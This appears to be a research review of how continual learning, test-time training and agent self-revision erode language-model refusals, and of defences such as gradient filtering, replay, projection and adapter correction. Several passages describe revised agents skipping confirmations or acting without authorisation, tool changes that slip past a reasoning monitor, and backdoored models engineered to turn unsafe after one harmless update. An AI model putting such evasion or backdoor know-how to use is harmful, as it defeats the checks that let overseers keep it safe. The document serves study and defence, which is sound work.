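Agents that had revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%). Unchanged copies failed none, because an automated search had rewritten the tests to find versions that the revised agent failed and the unchanged one passed. Across every version the search tried, the revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32.2%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24.3%). In 242 of these cases only the unchanged agent failed, so revisions sometimes prevented harm. The difference of about 8 points is a better estimate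 of the revisions' effect than 43.9 points, though it may still be too high because the search selected for failures by the revised agents.

Most of these failures, which include leaked information, invented facts and rules applied in the wrong setting, have little to do with refusing harmful requests. The closest category to refusal is the erosion of guardrails, where an agent skips a confirmation or acts without authorisation. Revised agents failed 45.0% of the tests in this category. They also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, so providers have a good reason to keep the revisions.

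### Inspecting, undoing and spreading an update

Stored text is much easier to inspect than weights, because a provider can read an agent's notes but can normally judge a weight update only by testing the model's behaviour. However, reading the notes one at a time may not reveal the danger. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each memory was harmless on its own, but their combined effect made the agent less safe.

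Changes to tools are even harder to check. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks responses that seem risky. On Kimi K2.5, it caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory procedures, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools. One revised tool removed private details only if the agent asked it to, so the agent's reasoning could look harmless while the tool exposed them.

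Deleting a note doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it, or remove other notes written under its influence. When the change is in the weights, a provider that doesn't want to restore an earlier copy could hope that later feedback would correct the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their model quickly reversed a preference for casual answers when the simulated user started asking for the opposite. But the model kept old preferences that were compatible with the new ones. Willingness to help with harmful requests is compatible with nearly everything that ordinary users want, so their feedback might never remove it.

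A shared memory can spread harm faster than shared weights because it can affect other users as soon as an agent writes to it, whereas new weights reach them only at the next release, which the provider can test first. Harmful content can also enter through public code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious of six models declined only 7.28% of the time. Adding an instruction to check for safety first raised that rate to 69.0%.

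Contact with shared content doesn't always do harm. Liu and colleagues monitored agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They report that these interactions may not have made the agents less safe.

### The last-mover argument

The 2026 LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety training has a last-mover advantage as long as no other training follows it. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, would remove that advantage. It would also weaken other precautions, such as leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data, because users could later teach the model that material piece by piece. Those pieces would be harder to filter out than a complete dataset uploaded for fine-tuning.

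The post describes three ways a model's values might change. In the first, the developer loses control over what the model learns from. During safety training, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed model learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. The experiments with votes and refunds support this part of the argument, since in both the system learned what earned approval.

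Reflection is the second way an agent's goals could change. An agent that thinks about its goals might replace several of them with one simpler, broader principle, as some people move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. It might also notice that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty sometimes conflict, and decide to prioritize one. A frozen model without memory loses such conclusions when the conversation ends, but a model that keeps learning could carry them into later work. Researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way.

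Values could also spread between copies of a model through shared memories or shared weight updates. The nearest existing cases are indirect, with some chatbot personas encouraging users to post prompts that recreate the persona elsewhere. The post argues that the values of an agent that wants long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because the agent would have a motive to pass them on. This argument and the one about reflection are forecasts that none of the experiments on stored experience or user feedback tested.

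The severity of these risks would depend on the kind of update. The authors worry most about updates that people cannot read and that can move a model any distance from the version its developer tested. They think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer such systems to the public, though competition from open models could change that. They generally prefer learning through text, but note that an agent whose experience is all in ordinary files could be copied without anyone stealing its weights.

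Persistence could also help with oversight. Memories in plain language would give a monitor more to read than a single conversation, and a developer could correct a failure soon after it appeared. A reader replied that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, and would be harder to fake. Inspecting memories would be less useful against the problem Zhao and colleagues found, where the agents had nothing to hide and their memories looked harmless.

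Later learning can reinforce safety training as well as weaken it. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) rose much less, although the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) also made refusal more common in most of Khattar and colleagues' runs on harmful prompts. The post suggests that a well-established character might survive reflection and further training, particularly if the developer repeated a little character training before each release.

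A developer could try repeating safety training after each round of learning, so that it is again the most recent update to the weights. Shao and colleagues tried a short version of this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained itself with Absolute-Zero. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

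## Measuring safety before and after an update

A weight update can weaken a model's refusals and also make its text incoherent, and a safety judge can misclassify incoherent text as a failure to refuse. Measuring refusal therefore takes more care after an update than before.

### Broken answers that count as harmful

Test-time training (TTT) trains a model on very little text, so the model can easily overfit. An overfitted model may repeat the opening from its training data, loop over the same few words, copy the prompt back or produce gibberish. These answers contain no harmful information, but many begin by agreeing to help. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 of them and gave them to Llama 3 70B, the judge in their experiments. It marked all 50 as unsafe, although its instructions were to count agreement without harmful content as safe.

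They then added the 50 to a set of 300 answers from JailbreakBench that people had already labelled. The judge's accuracy was 91% on the original set and 78% on the enlarged one. The size of this 13-point drop depends on the share of broken answers, which was one in seven here. The error would be smaller if updates rarely broke the model and larger if they often did.

Antonelli and colleagues tried two kinds of validity check. The first is a set of rules for detecting repeated text, copied prompts, a narrow vocabulary and abnormally long words. The second uses a language model to judge whether an answer has real content, harmful or not.

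| Check | Broken answers judged unsafe | Harmful answers missed | Accuracy on all 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 6 | 78.0% |
| Rules | 5 of 50 | 6 | 90.9% |
| Language model | 0 of 50 | 26 | 88.0% |
| Language model, revised instructions | 0 of 50 | 6 | 92.3% |

The rules missed five neatly formatted lists of steps with placeholders in place of content. The language model caught those, but it also rejected real answers that stopped mid-sentence because JailbreakBench cuts answers off at 150 tokens. Telling it to ignore the cut-offs solved the problem. The researchers made that change in response to errors on this same benchmark, so 92.3% may be a little high.

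In the study's main results, a broken answer counts as safe. This avoids inflating the attack success rate (ASR), but it can hide an increase in the model's tendency to comply. Suppose an updated model gives 40 harmful answers, 40 gibberish answers and 20 refusals. Its ASR is 40%, the same as for a model that gives 40 harmful answers and 60 refusals, but two-thirds of the updated model's readable answers are harmful. An attacker who trained it a little less might get far more harmful answers. Reporting the share of broken answers separately would reveal the difference.

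Judges can also be wrong about answers that make sense. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's answers became less accurate on those of other models, and that accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. An updated model is in effect a new model, so the judge's error rate may change along with the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

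measured ASR = s × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR).

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 5% both before and after an update, and the judge correctly flags 95% of successful attacks. If the share of failed attacks it wrongly flags rises from 2% to 12% because the model's answers have become stranger, the measured ASR rises from about 7% to 16% with no change in refusal. To rule this out, human labelers would need to label a sample of answers from both the original and updated models.

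### One try or ten

The mean ASR and ASR@10 can give different impressions of the same update. Let pᵢ be the chance that one answer to request i is harmful. The mean ASR is then the average of pᵢ over all requests, while the expected ASR@10 is the average of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰.

In Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, two updates on five examples each, one to Llama 3 8B and one to Gemma 7B, both produced an ASR@10 of 94%. The mean ASR was 38.8% for Llama and 71.2% for Gemma. An attacker with ten tries would do equally well with either model, but one with a single try would get a harmful answer nearly twice as often from Gemma.

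ASR@10 is most useful when failures are rare. If every request has a 2% chance of a harmful answer, ASR@10 is 18%, which a modest test can detect. Once the chance reaches 26%, ASR@10 is already 95% and has almost no room to rise, so mean ASR is better for comparing strong attacks.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that sampling more answers per request, and counting the request as a success if any answer succeeds, can raise a jailbreak's attack success rate. It criticises a comparison between the best of 392 attempts and a single attempt, likening it to comparing two-year survival in one patient group with three-year survival in another. A safety test therefore needs the same number of attempts per request and the same sampling settings before and after the update.

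### What 50 requests can show

With 50 requests, even a large effect has a wide margin of error. The intervals below use the exact binomial method.

| Requests with a harmful answer | ASR@10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 0.5–14% |
| 4 of 50 | 8% | 2–19% |
| 19 of 50 | 38% | 25–53% |
| 47 of 50 | 94% | 83–99% |

The usual 95% confidence interval, based on the normal distribution, works badly here. For 2 of 50 it runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, and for 0 of 50 it has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Many evaluations have had no error bars, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observed of standard question-and-answer tests.

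Because the models before and after an update are tested on the same 50 requests, researchers can get more from the data by counting how many requests changed from refusal to a harmful answer and how many changed back. If the update had no effect, the two changes would be equally likely. Six changes towards harm and none back would be significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.03), but five would not (p ≈ 0.06). With 50 requests, a rise of less than 12 points in ASR@10 therefore can't be significant on this test. Under prompt-only training, the rise from 1 request to 19 for Qwen2.5 7B is clearly significant, while the rise from 2 to 4 for the larger Llama is not.

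Sampling more answers to each request helps less than adding requests, because answers to the same request tend to agree. If the correlation between them is ρ, then m answers to each of n requests carry about as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 50 requests, ten answers each and ρ = 0.5, the 500 answers are worth about 91.

A result of zero needs the same caution. Prompt-only training through the Tinker service produced no harmful answers in 500 attempts, but these were ten tries at each of only 50 requests. With 95% confidence, the share of similar requests that would yield a harmful answer within ten tries could still be as high as 5.8%. Showing that this share is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out how much a single test can establish about such rare failures.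 A service that updates on every request is harder to test, because each of the 3,000 requests would need its own realistic update.

These calculations also treat the requests as a random draw from everything people might ask. Researchers usually pick them by hand, so the real uncertainty is greater. They should choose the number of training steps on one set of requests and report results on another, so that they don't favor a setting that did well by luck.

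### Harmless requests and ordinary tasks

Evaluations need to report both the attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate for harmless requests. Some of Antonelli and colleagues' updates made a model comply with more harmful requests and also refuse more harmless ones, and either figure alone would have shown only one of these problems.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks helps to identify a broken model, like the small Llama in Khattar and colleagues' experiments, whose attack success rate and maths accuracy both ended near 1%. It also shows whether a provider would use the update. Antonelli and colleagues did not report whether their settings improved performance on any task.

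### What a test before the update can establish

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs, can establish that the model's refusals will survive an update. A provider therefore cannot rely on such tests of the original model, however thorough, to avoid the expense of testing every updated one.

They start with a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where y is an unacceptable answer to x. A model f is statically aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer:

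f(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O.

Now let V be the data for an update and α the step size. One gradient step changes the weights to

θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V).

The model is robustly aligned for V if it still gives no forbidden answer after this step, whatever the value of α. The requirement covers only a single step, but it is strict because it includes steps far larger than any provider would take.

Under the theorem's conditions, static alignment does not imply robust alignment for any non-empty O and V, even if V is entirely harmless. Unlimited questioning of the original model would not show whether it is robustly aligned, because two models can give identical answers to every input and still respond differently to training.

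Two models that give identical answers can respond differently to the same training step. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, so that f(x) = w₂w₁x. In model A both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both models return x for every x, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. We then train each model for one step on an input of 1 with a target of 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Model A's answer to 1 moves from 1 to 1.02, while model B's moves to 2.00. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so B's large w₁ causes a large change in w₂.

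The proof does the same with matrices. It writes the network's last layer as a product W₂W₁ and inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse:

f(x) = W₂W₁x = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x.

A cancels out of the answer but not out of the gradient. After one step of size η, the answer to a chosen input x₀ is

f₊(x₀) = f(x₀) − η(x̄ᵀx₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ − ηx̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + η²(x̄ᵀW₁ᵀW₂ᵀ)(x̄ᵀx₀),

where S = AAᵀ and x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. S appears only in the two middle terms, so someone who controls A can adjust them until f₊(x₀) equals any forbidden value, without changing any answer before the update.

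The proof covers a simplified case in which the output is a single number, the loss is squared error, and only the last two layers change. It also assumes that the model makes some error on V, that x₀ is not related to x̄ in certain special ways, such as being at right angles to it, and that whoever chooses A knows V and the step size. Bakman and colleagues say the argument extends to other losses but prove it only for squared error. Language models produce text from many layers, so the theorem is a reason to suspect a problem in them, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

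A second theorem concerns how much misbehaviour a model can hide. With a hidden layer of width h, one update can bring out up to h − 1 forbidden pairs at once. The limit grows with width because each pair adds one equation that A must satisfy, and a wider layer provides more unknowns with which to satisfy them.

### Language models that fail after one harmless step

Bakman and colleagues deliberately built language models with this fault, starting from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Their training rewarded safe answers from the current weights and harmful answers from the weights after a simulated update on 32 ordinary instructions. They did the same for honesty, where the model learned to lie after the update, and for privacy, where it learned to reveal previously withheld facts about fictional authors. The table shows the effect of one real update on those 32 instructions.

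| Measure, before → after | Original Llama | Altered Llama | Altered Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% | 94.8% → 4.4% |
| Safe answers, Aegis 2.0 | 97.0% → 97.0% | 92.9% → 54.3% | 95.4% → 54.2% |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 96.6% → 96.5% | 94.7% → 42.7% | 97.5% → 46.0% |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 61.4% → 12.6% |
| Private facts revealed (0 to 1) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

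General damage doesn't explain these results well. In the privacy experiment, the altered models kept nearly all their accuracy on questions about real authors and world facts. A second judge also rated the altered models' answers to harmful requests as far more harmful after the update. The fault persisted after 200 steps on ordinary instructions that the researchers had not used to build it, with the altered Llama still giving safe answers to only 31.7% of the AdvBench requests.

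Whether an update triggered the fault, however, depended on its training data and step size. One step on Dolly, another set of general instructions, cut the altered Llama's safe answers on AdvBench to 22.3%, but one step on school maths problems left them at 92.3%. In versions built for a larger step size, the maths problems also triggered the fault. The researchers tried three step sizes and could not build a working version with the smallest. Those models were already fairly unsafe before the update, and it made little difference.

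The experiment on scale supports a narrower claim than the paper's summary suggests. Bakman and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 2 to 16 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and counted how many random token sequences each could hide until an update revealed them. The number grew roughly in line with the rank. This shows that more trainable parameters can hide more, as the second theorem predicts, but every adapter was attached to the same model, so the experiment did not compare small language models with large ones.

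### Planted faults and ordinary models

These results don't show that ordinary training produces such models. The original Llama barely changed after one harmless step in any of the tests above. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether the fault can arise naturally. *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a LessWrong forum post about the work, describes the theorems as existence results and a natural occurrence as unlikely. Gradual loss of refusal over hundreds of harmless steps is well documented, but a provider can detect it by testing at intervals.

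The altered language models were not exact copies of the originals, so a thorough enough test might have told them apart before the update. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add any fixed benchmark to the training data and teach the model to pass it. That works for public benchmarks, but a provider with a private set of test requests would be harder to fool. However, the altered models also passed tests on requests they had never seen.

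The most plausible danger is therefore a fault that someone has planted in a model before publishing it. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) planted such a fault in Llama-3.2-3B. The altered model's jailbreak rate was 3.1% when first downloaded, slightly below the original's 4.4%, but rose to between 55.5% and 94.7% after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four ordinary datasets. Fine-tuning on the same datasets also raised the original model's rate, to between 11.0% and 42.7%, so the planted fault accounts for only part of the rise. Maths data triggered the fault most strongly, perhaps because the training was much longer than a single step and the attackers had prepared the model for random changes to its weights. The altered model scored 56.4 on a maths test, compared with 68.5 for the original, so a careful user might have suspected a problem.

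A company that updates its own model has less reason to worry about sabotage than one that adds TTT to weights from an unknown publisher. In the second case, an ordinary customer's request could accidentally trigger a fault planted in the weights.

### Testing, inspecting or restricting updates

Bakman and colleagues conclude that any safety guarantee has to rest on the model's behaviour after the update, on its weights, or on the update rule. Testing behaviour is currently the most practical option. A provider can sample realistic requests, apply its own update procedure to copies of the model, and run safety tests on each copy, so that the tests cover updated models like those that will answer users.

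Testing a sample of updates can miss the ones that cause failures. If 1% of updates cause a failure, a test of 100 random updates has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a test of 300 has a 5% chance. Testing 300 updated copies on 50 requests with ten answers each would take 150,000 answers. The sample also has to resemble real use, since the altered Llama would have passed a test that used only maths updates. Random sampling is also of little use for estimating the harm an attacker could do by searching for the worst update.

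Testers should discard the copies they test, so that the model doesn't learn from the evaluations. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan warns that a model that keeps learning may overfit to repeated evaluations. She suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan says nobody has yet applied this method to continual learning, and she doesn't expect it to be sufficient alone.

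Inspecting the weights could in principle detect differences that black-box tests cannot. Models A and B above, for example, are easy to tell apart once their weights are visible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, which might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. But the tools for this don't exist yet, and when Yu and colleagues searched repeatedly for refusal circuits, the sets of neurons they found overlapped by only 26%. Checking the original model once would not be enough either. In the proof, the robust model and its fragile twin share every layer before the last two, so a refusal mechanism in those earlier layers would look intact in both.

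Restricting the update rule reduces the number of possible models a test has to cover. The Oxford Martin initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and evaluating it again whenever it exceeds that limit. Choosing what to measure is difficult. In the small example, model B's weights moved about seven times as far as model A's, but its answer changed about 50 times as much. A limit on weight change could therefore block useful updates to one model and allow dangerous ones to another. Measuring drift in the answers avoids this, but only for the questions in the test. A provider would do best to fix the update rule first and then test samples of the updates it allows.

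### Rules written for a fixed model

Release-time testing and much AI regulation assume that people use the same model that evaluators tested. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that provisions of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, which becomes a poorer guide to capability if models keep learning in use. An audit before release would also miss any later weakening of safeguards by a user, perhaps by accident, and it would be harder to assign liability to the developer, an intermediary or the user. The Oxford Martin initiative proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned and continuous certification in place of a single approval. Chan doubts that current evaluations are cheap enough to repeat continually, and she asks what would happen if every Fortune 500 company had its own model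 that updated every minute. Where updates last for only a single request, regulators would have to assess the provider's update procedure, including the data it accepts and the limits it sets, instead of any one version of the model.

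## Methods for keeping refusal intact during updates

A provider can try to protect refusal by choosing what the model trains on, by altering the update, or by checking and correcting the new weights afterwards. It can also leave the update alone and limit what reaches users. Researchers have tested most of these methods only in ordinary fine-tuning, with thousands of examples and hours of computing time. A model that trains on one user's request may have five examples and a few seconds, so a method that works in fine-tuning may be too slow or need more data than the request provides.

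### Choosing the training examples

Bach and colleagues, who found that the examples with the largest gradients do the most damage to refusal, turned that finding into a filter. For each batch of training data, it works in three steps:

1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68%.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
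3. Train on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, up to 20% of the original batch.

The filter was tested on three models, each fine-tuned on four benign datasets in turn. Averaged over the sequence, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Random selection lowered the ASR only to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, respectively. Capping the size of every gradient lowered it only to 31.2% for Qwen2.5, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of the steps. Choosing the smallest gradients preserved refusal even better than the filter but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The filter needs no safety data and increases computation by 51%.

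Comparing each example's gradient with the batch median would be hard to do for a single request. A lone prompt has no batch to be compared with, and if a request contains five examples, an attacker who wrote all of them also controls the median. A provider could compare gradients with those typical of past traffic instead, but an attacker might write text that produces typical gradients, just as prompts that combined maths with harmful requests passed the numeric filter for test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL).

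### Replaying refusals

Replay mixes old safety examples into the new training data. The version that worked best for Alssum and colleagues, called dark experience replay, stores harmful prompts together with the safety-trained model's logits z, the raw scores it gave to each possible next token. Fine-tuning then lowers

L = L(user's data) + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where f(x) is the current model's logits for a stored prompt x. The second term grows as the model's response to harmful prompts drifts from the original.

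In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on maths problems with harmful examples mixed in. When 10% of the data was harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) was 76.7% without a defence and 2.3% with replay. At 30%, the figures were 84.8% and 4.8%. The replay set held only 250 examples, and cutting it to 50 raised the ASR at the 10% level to 3.5%. Replay lowered maths accuracy slightly, from 22.4% to 20.8%. With replay, the model also refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 1.3% for the undefended model, which refused almost nothing.

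A related method keeps the model's internal states on the user's data close to those of the original model, without storing any safety data. It held the attack success rate to 2.7% when 10% of the data was harmful, but the rate rose to 55.6% at 20%.

Replaying a few stored refusals in each step of a per-request update would take little extra computation. However, harmful data never exceeded 30% of the total in these tests, while an attacker's few-shot examples can all be harmful. Whether replay would still preserve refusal in that case is unknown.

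### Projecting out the harmful part of an update

One gradient step can improve a model at the user's task and weaken its refusals at the same time. Projection removes the part of the step that weakens refusal. Let u be the proposed change to the weights, and let s be the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on a set of stored refusals. If u · s is negative, the change conflicts with safety, and the method replaces it with

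u′ = u − (u · s / ‖s‖²) s.

For a model with two weights, suppose u = (−3, 4) and s = (1, 0). Then u · s = −3, and u′ = (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The model keeps the part of the update that doesn't oppose s. If u had been (3, 4), the method would have left it unchanged, because that update strengthens refusal.

Alssum and colleagues tested this rule too. With benign maths data, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 66.0% to 0.9%, about as well as replay did. With 10% harmful data, the ASR was 16.6%, seven times the rate with replay.

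Projection protects refusal only to first order, meaning that it assumes the safety loss changes in a straight line. For a step Δ, the loss actually changes by about

g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is its gradient and H describes how the gradient itself changes, or the curvature. Projection makes the first term zero or negative and leaves the second. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection for the reverse problem, protecting general abilities during safety training, and are explicit that it offers no global guarantee.

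The second term matters more as steps get larger. Suppose the weights are at (0, 0) and the safety loss nearby is −w₁ + ½w₂², so that s is again (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the original update moves the weights to (−0.3, 0.4) and raises the loss by 0.38. The projected update moves them to (0, 0.4) and raises it by 0.08, so projection prevents about four-fifths of the increase. With a step size of 1, the original update raises the loss by 11 and the projected update raises it by 8, so projection prevents only about a quarter of the increase. Test-time training (TTT) can involve one or a few large steps, for which projection gives the weakest protection. Taking smaller steps and recomputing s after each one would help, but each recomputation requires another pass over the safety examples.

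Another weakness is that the direction s reflects the average loss over the stored refusals, which can stay the same while the model stops refusing one kind of request. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead allow the loss to rise by more than a set amount on at most 5% of safety examples. If an update would break this limit, their method makes the smallest correction that prevents it, which roughly doubles the time per step.

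The researchers tested the defence on data that was half harmful. Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 35.0% of test prompts before it trained on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. After this training, the rate was 54.6% without the defence and 34.0% with it. Llama-3.1-8B started at 78.6%, up from 55.3% before the researchers' own safety training. These results show that the method can keep a model's rate of harmful answers close to where it started, but they can't show that it preserves strong refusal, because none of the models had strong refusal to begin with.

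### Erosion over successive domains

A service that keeps its updates needs protection that lasts through many rounds of training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, measured how safety changes as a model learns one subject after another, and combined several defences to slow the loss:

1. Before training, the system uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that most affect the model's safe answers. On average, about eight directions per layer captured 90% of the variation.
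2. During training, it removes most of the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, whichever way it points. A separate penalty keeps the model's answers to the safety examples close to what they were.
3. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, it trains for 200 steps on a mix of safety examples and data from that subject.
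4. It then recomputes the protected directions and merges them with the old ones.

The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score after 5,000 examples from each subject. The score is an average of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias. SafeGrad is an earlier method based on projection.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
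| 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Without a defence, the losses grew over the first three subjects, from 13.1 points to 16.8 and then 17.9. SafeAnchor lost about two points per subject with no sign of levelling off, so a service that kept training long enough would probably still need new safety training.

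The scores warrant some caution. A starting average of 91.4 would require a truthfulness score of at least 74%, even if the model scored perfectly on refusal and bias. Bach and colleagues measured 38% to 50% on the same truthfulness benchmark for newer models they had fine-tuned. Different scoring rules might explain the gap.

Most of the benefit came from projection. In its strict form, it raised the score after three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered task performance by 4.4 points. The other parts brought the score to 85.2 and recovered most of the lost performance. Guo and colleagues also attacked the finished models with machine-searched prompt suffixes. The SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of these attacks, and the undefended model refused 31.2%. The search ran for 20 steps instead of the usual 500, and it targeted the prompt, not the training data.

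Finding the directions took about 12 minutes per subject, each training step took about 18% longer, and each safety check took about five minutes. These times are practical for a weekly update but far too slow for one that a user is waiting for. A service that resets its weights after each request could save much of this time by finding the directions once, because every update starts from the same weights. Guo and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning.

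### Constraining activations as well as weights

Peng and colleagues argue that protecting weights alone leaves a gap. A layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes both, the product changes by about

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀,

where the subscript 0 marks the original values. Holding W fixed removes only the second term, and holding h fixed removes only the first. This argument has a limit, since for a given prompt h can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. A strict constraint on every weight would therefore control both terms. But practical methods constrain only some of the weights, and then the gap is real.

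One method first records the inputs X that reach certain weight matrices when the original model refuses harmful prompts. It then allows only weight changes ΔW for which ΔWX is close to zero, so those matrices give nearly the same outputs for the recorded inputs. The method also constrains the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A penalty keeps the features linked to refusal close to their original values on harmful prompts.

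Averaged over three benign tasks, the share of harmful answers fell from 52.5% to 10.8% for Llama-2-7B, from 66.0% to 9.8% for Llama-3-8B, from 64.5% to 24.2% for Mistral-7B and from 42.2% to 10.1% for Gemma-2-9B. Task accuracy hardly changed. When half the training data was harmful, 30.8% of Llama-2-7B's answers were harmful, compared with 82.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The protection weakened as the researchers raised the learning rate, with the share of harmful answers rising from 35% to 68%. This again suggests that updates that make big changes quickly are hard to defend against. The provider also has to train the autoencoder in advance, on about 100 million tokens, and process a batch of harmful prompts at every step. All of these results come from ordinary fine-tuning.

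### Correcting the adapter afterwards

A provider can also let the update finish and then remove suspicious parts of it. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, begin with V, the difference between a model's weights after safety training and its weights after pre-training alone. The main input and output directions of V mark out a region of weight space associated with safety training. Their method splits a LoRA update into one part that lies inside this region on both the input and output sides, and three parts that lie partly or wholly outside. It keeps the inside part and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), with

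λ = E(part) / [E(inside) + 0.05 E(whole update)],

where E is the sum of squared entries. The larger an outside part is compared with the inside part, the more it shrinks.

Suppose the inside part has an E of 10, the part wholly outside has 80, and the two mixed parts have 5 each. The denominator of λ is 10 + 5 = 15. For the part wholly outside, λ is 80/15 = 5.33, so the method keeps 16% of it. For each mixed part, λ is 5/15 = 0.33, so the method keeps 75%.

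One study trained two models on 19,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. The correction lowered the attack success rate from 60.6% to 1.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 48.9% to 1.4% for Gemma-3-4B. Llama's score for following instructions fell from 83.0% to 79.2%, still above its 73.6% before fine-tuning. Gemma's rose slightly. Each result comes from a single training run. The study identified refusals by searching for common phrases, so an answer that opened with a refusal and then complied could count as safe.

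The correction needs no further training, and a provider can analyse V once for each model. That could make it fast enough for per-request updates, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested it only on adapters from ordinary fine-tuning. By its design, the correction would also keep nearly all of an update that exactly reversed safety training, because that update, −V, has the same directions as V and so lies almost entirely inside the protected region. The low attack rates suggest that the harmful training in this test mostly changed the weights in other ways, but an attacker who knew about the defence might be able to exploit this weakness.

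### Adding a safety network beside the model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network that uses the model's activations to classify each prompt. If the side network classifies a prompt as harmful, the system returns a refusal; otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers as usual. The side network adds 3% to 4% more parameters.

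A second network, trained in advance, generates the side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average activations on 50 sample prompts, so a new model needs no additional safety training. On 12 datasets that the generator hadn't seen, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B raised the average share of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and benchmark. The side network reduced these averages to 0.1% or lower. Task accuracy fell by less than a point on average, but by 3.5 points for Llama on one news-classification task.

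Running 50 sample prompts before every reply would take a lot of compute. It may not be necessary, because side networks generated for LoRA-tuned models also worked on fully fine-tuned versions, lowering the rate of harmful answers from 14.6% to 0.1%. The tests covered models that had finished training and harmful requests in plain wording. An inference-time update might distort the activations that the side network depends on, and a request that looks harmless could still lead to a harmful answer.

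### Rejecting the update

The only one of these methods designed for TTT is a detector that Antonelli and colleagues proposed in their May 2026 study. The provider compares the model before and after an update and rejects the update if harmful text has become much easier for the model to predict. The provider does not have to inspect the user's data.

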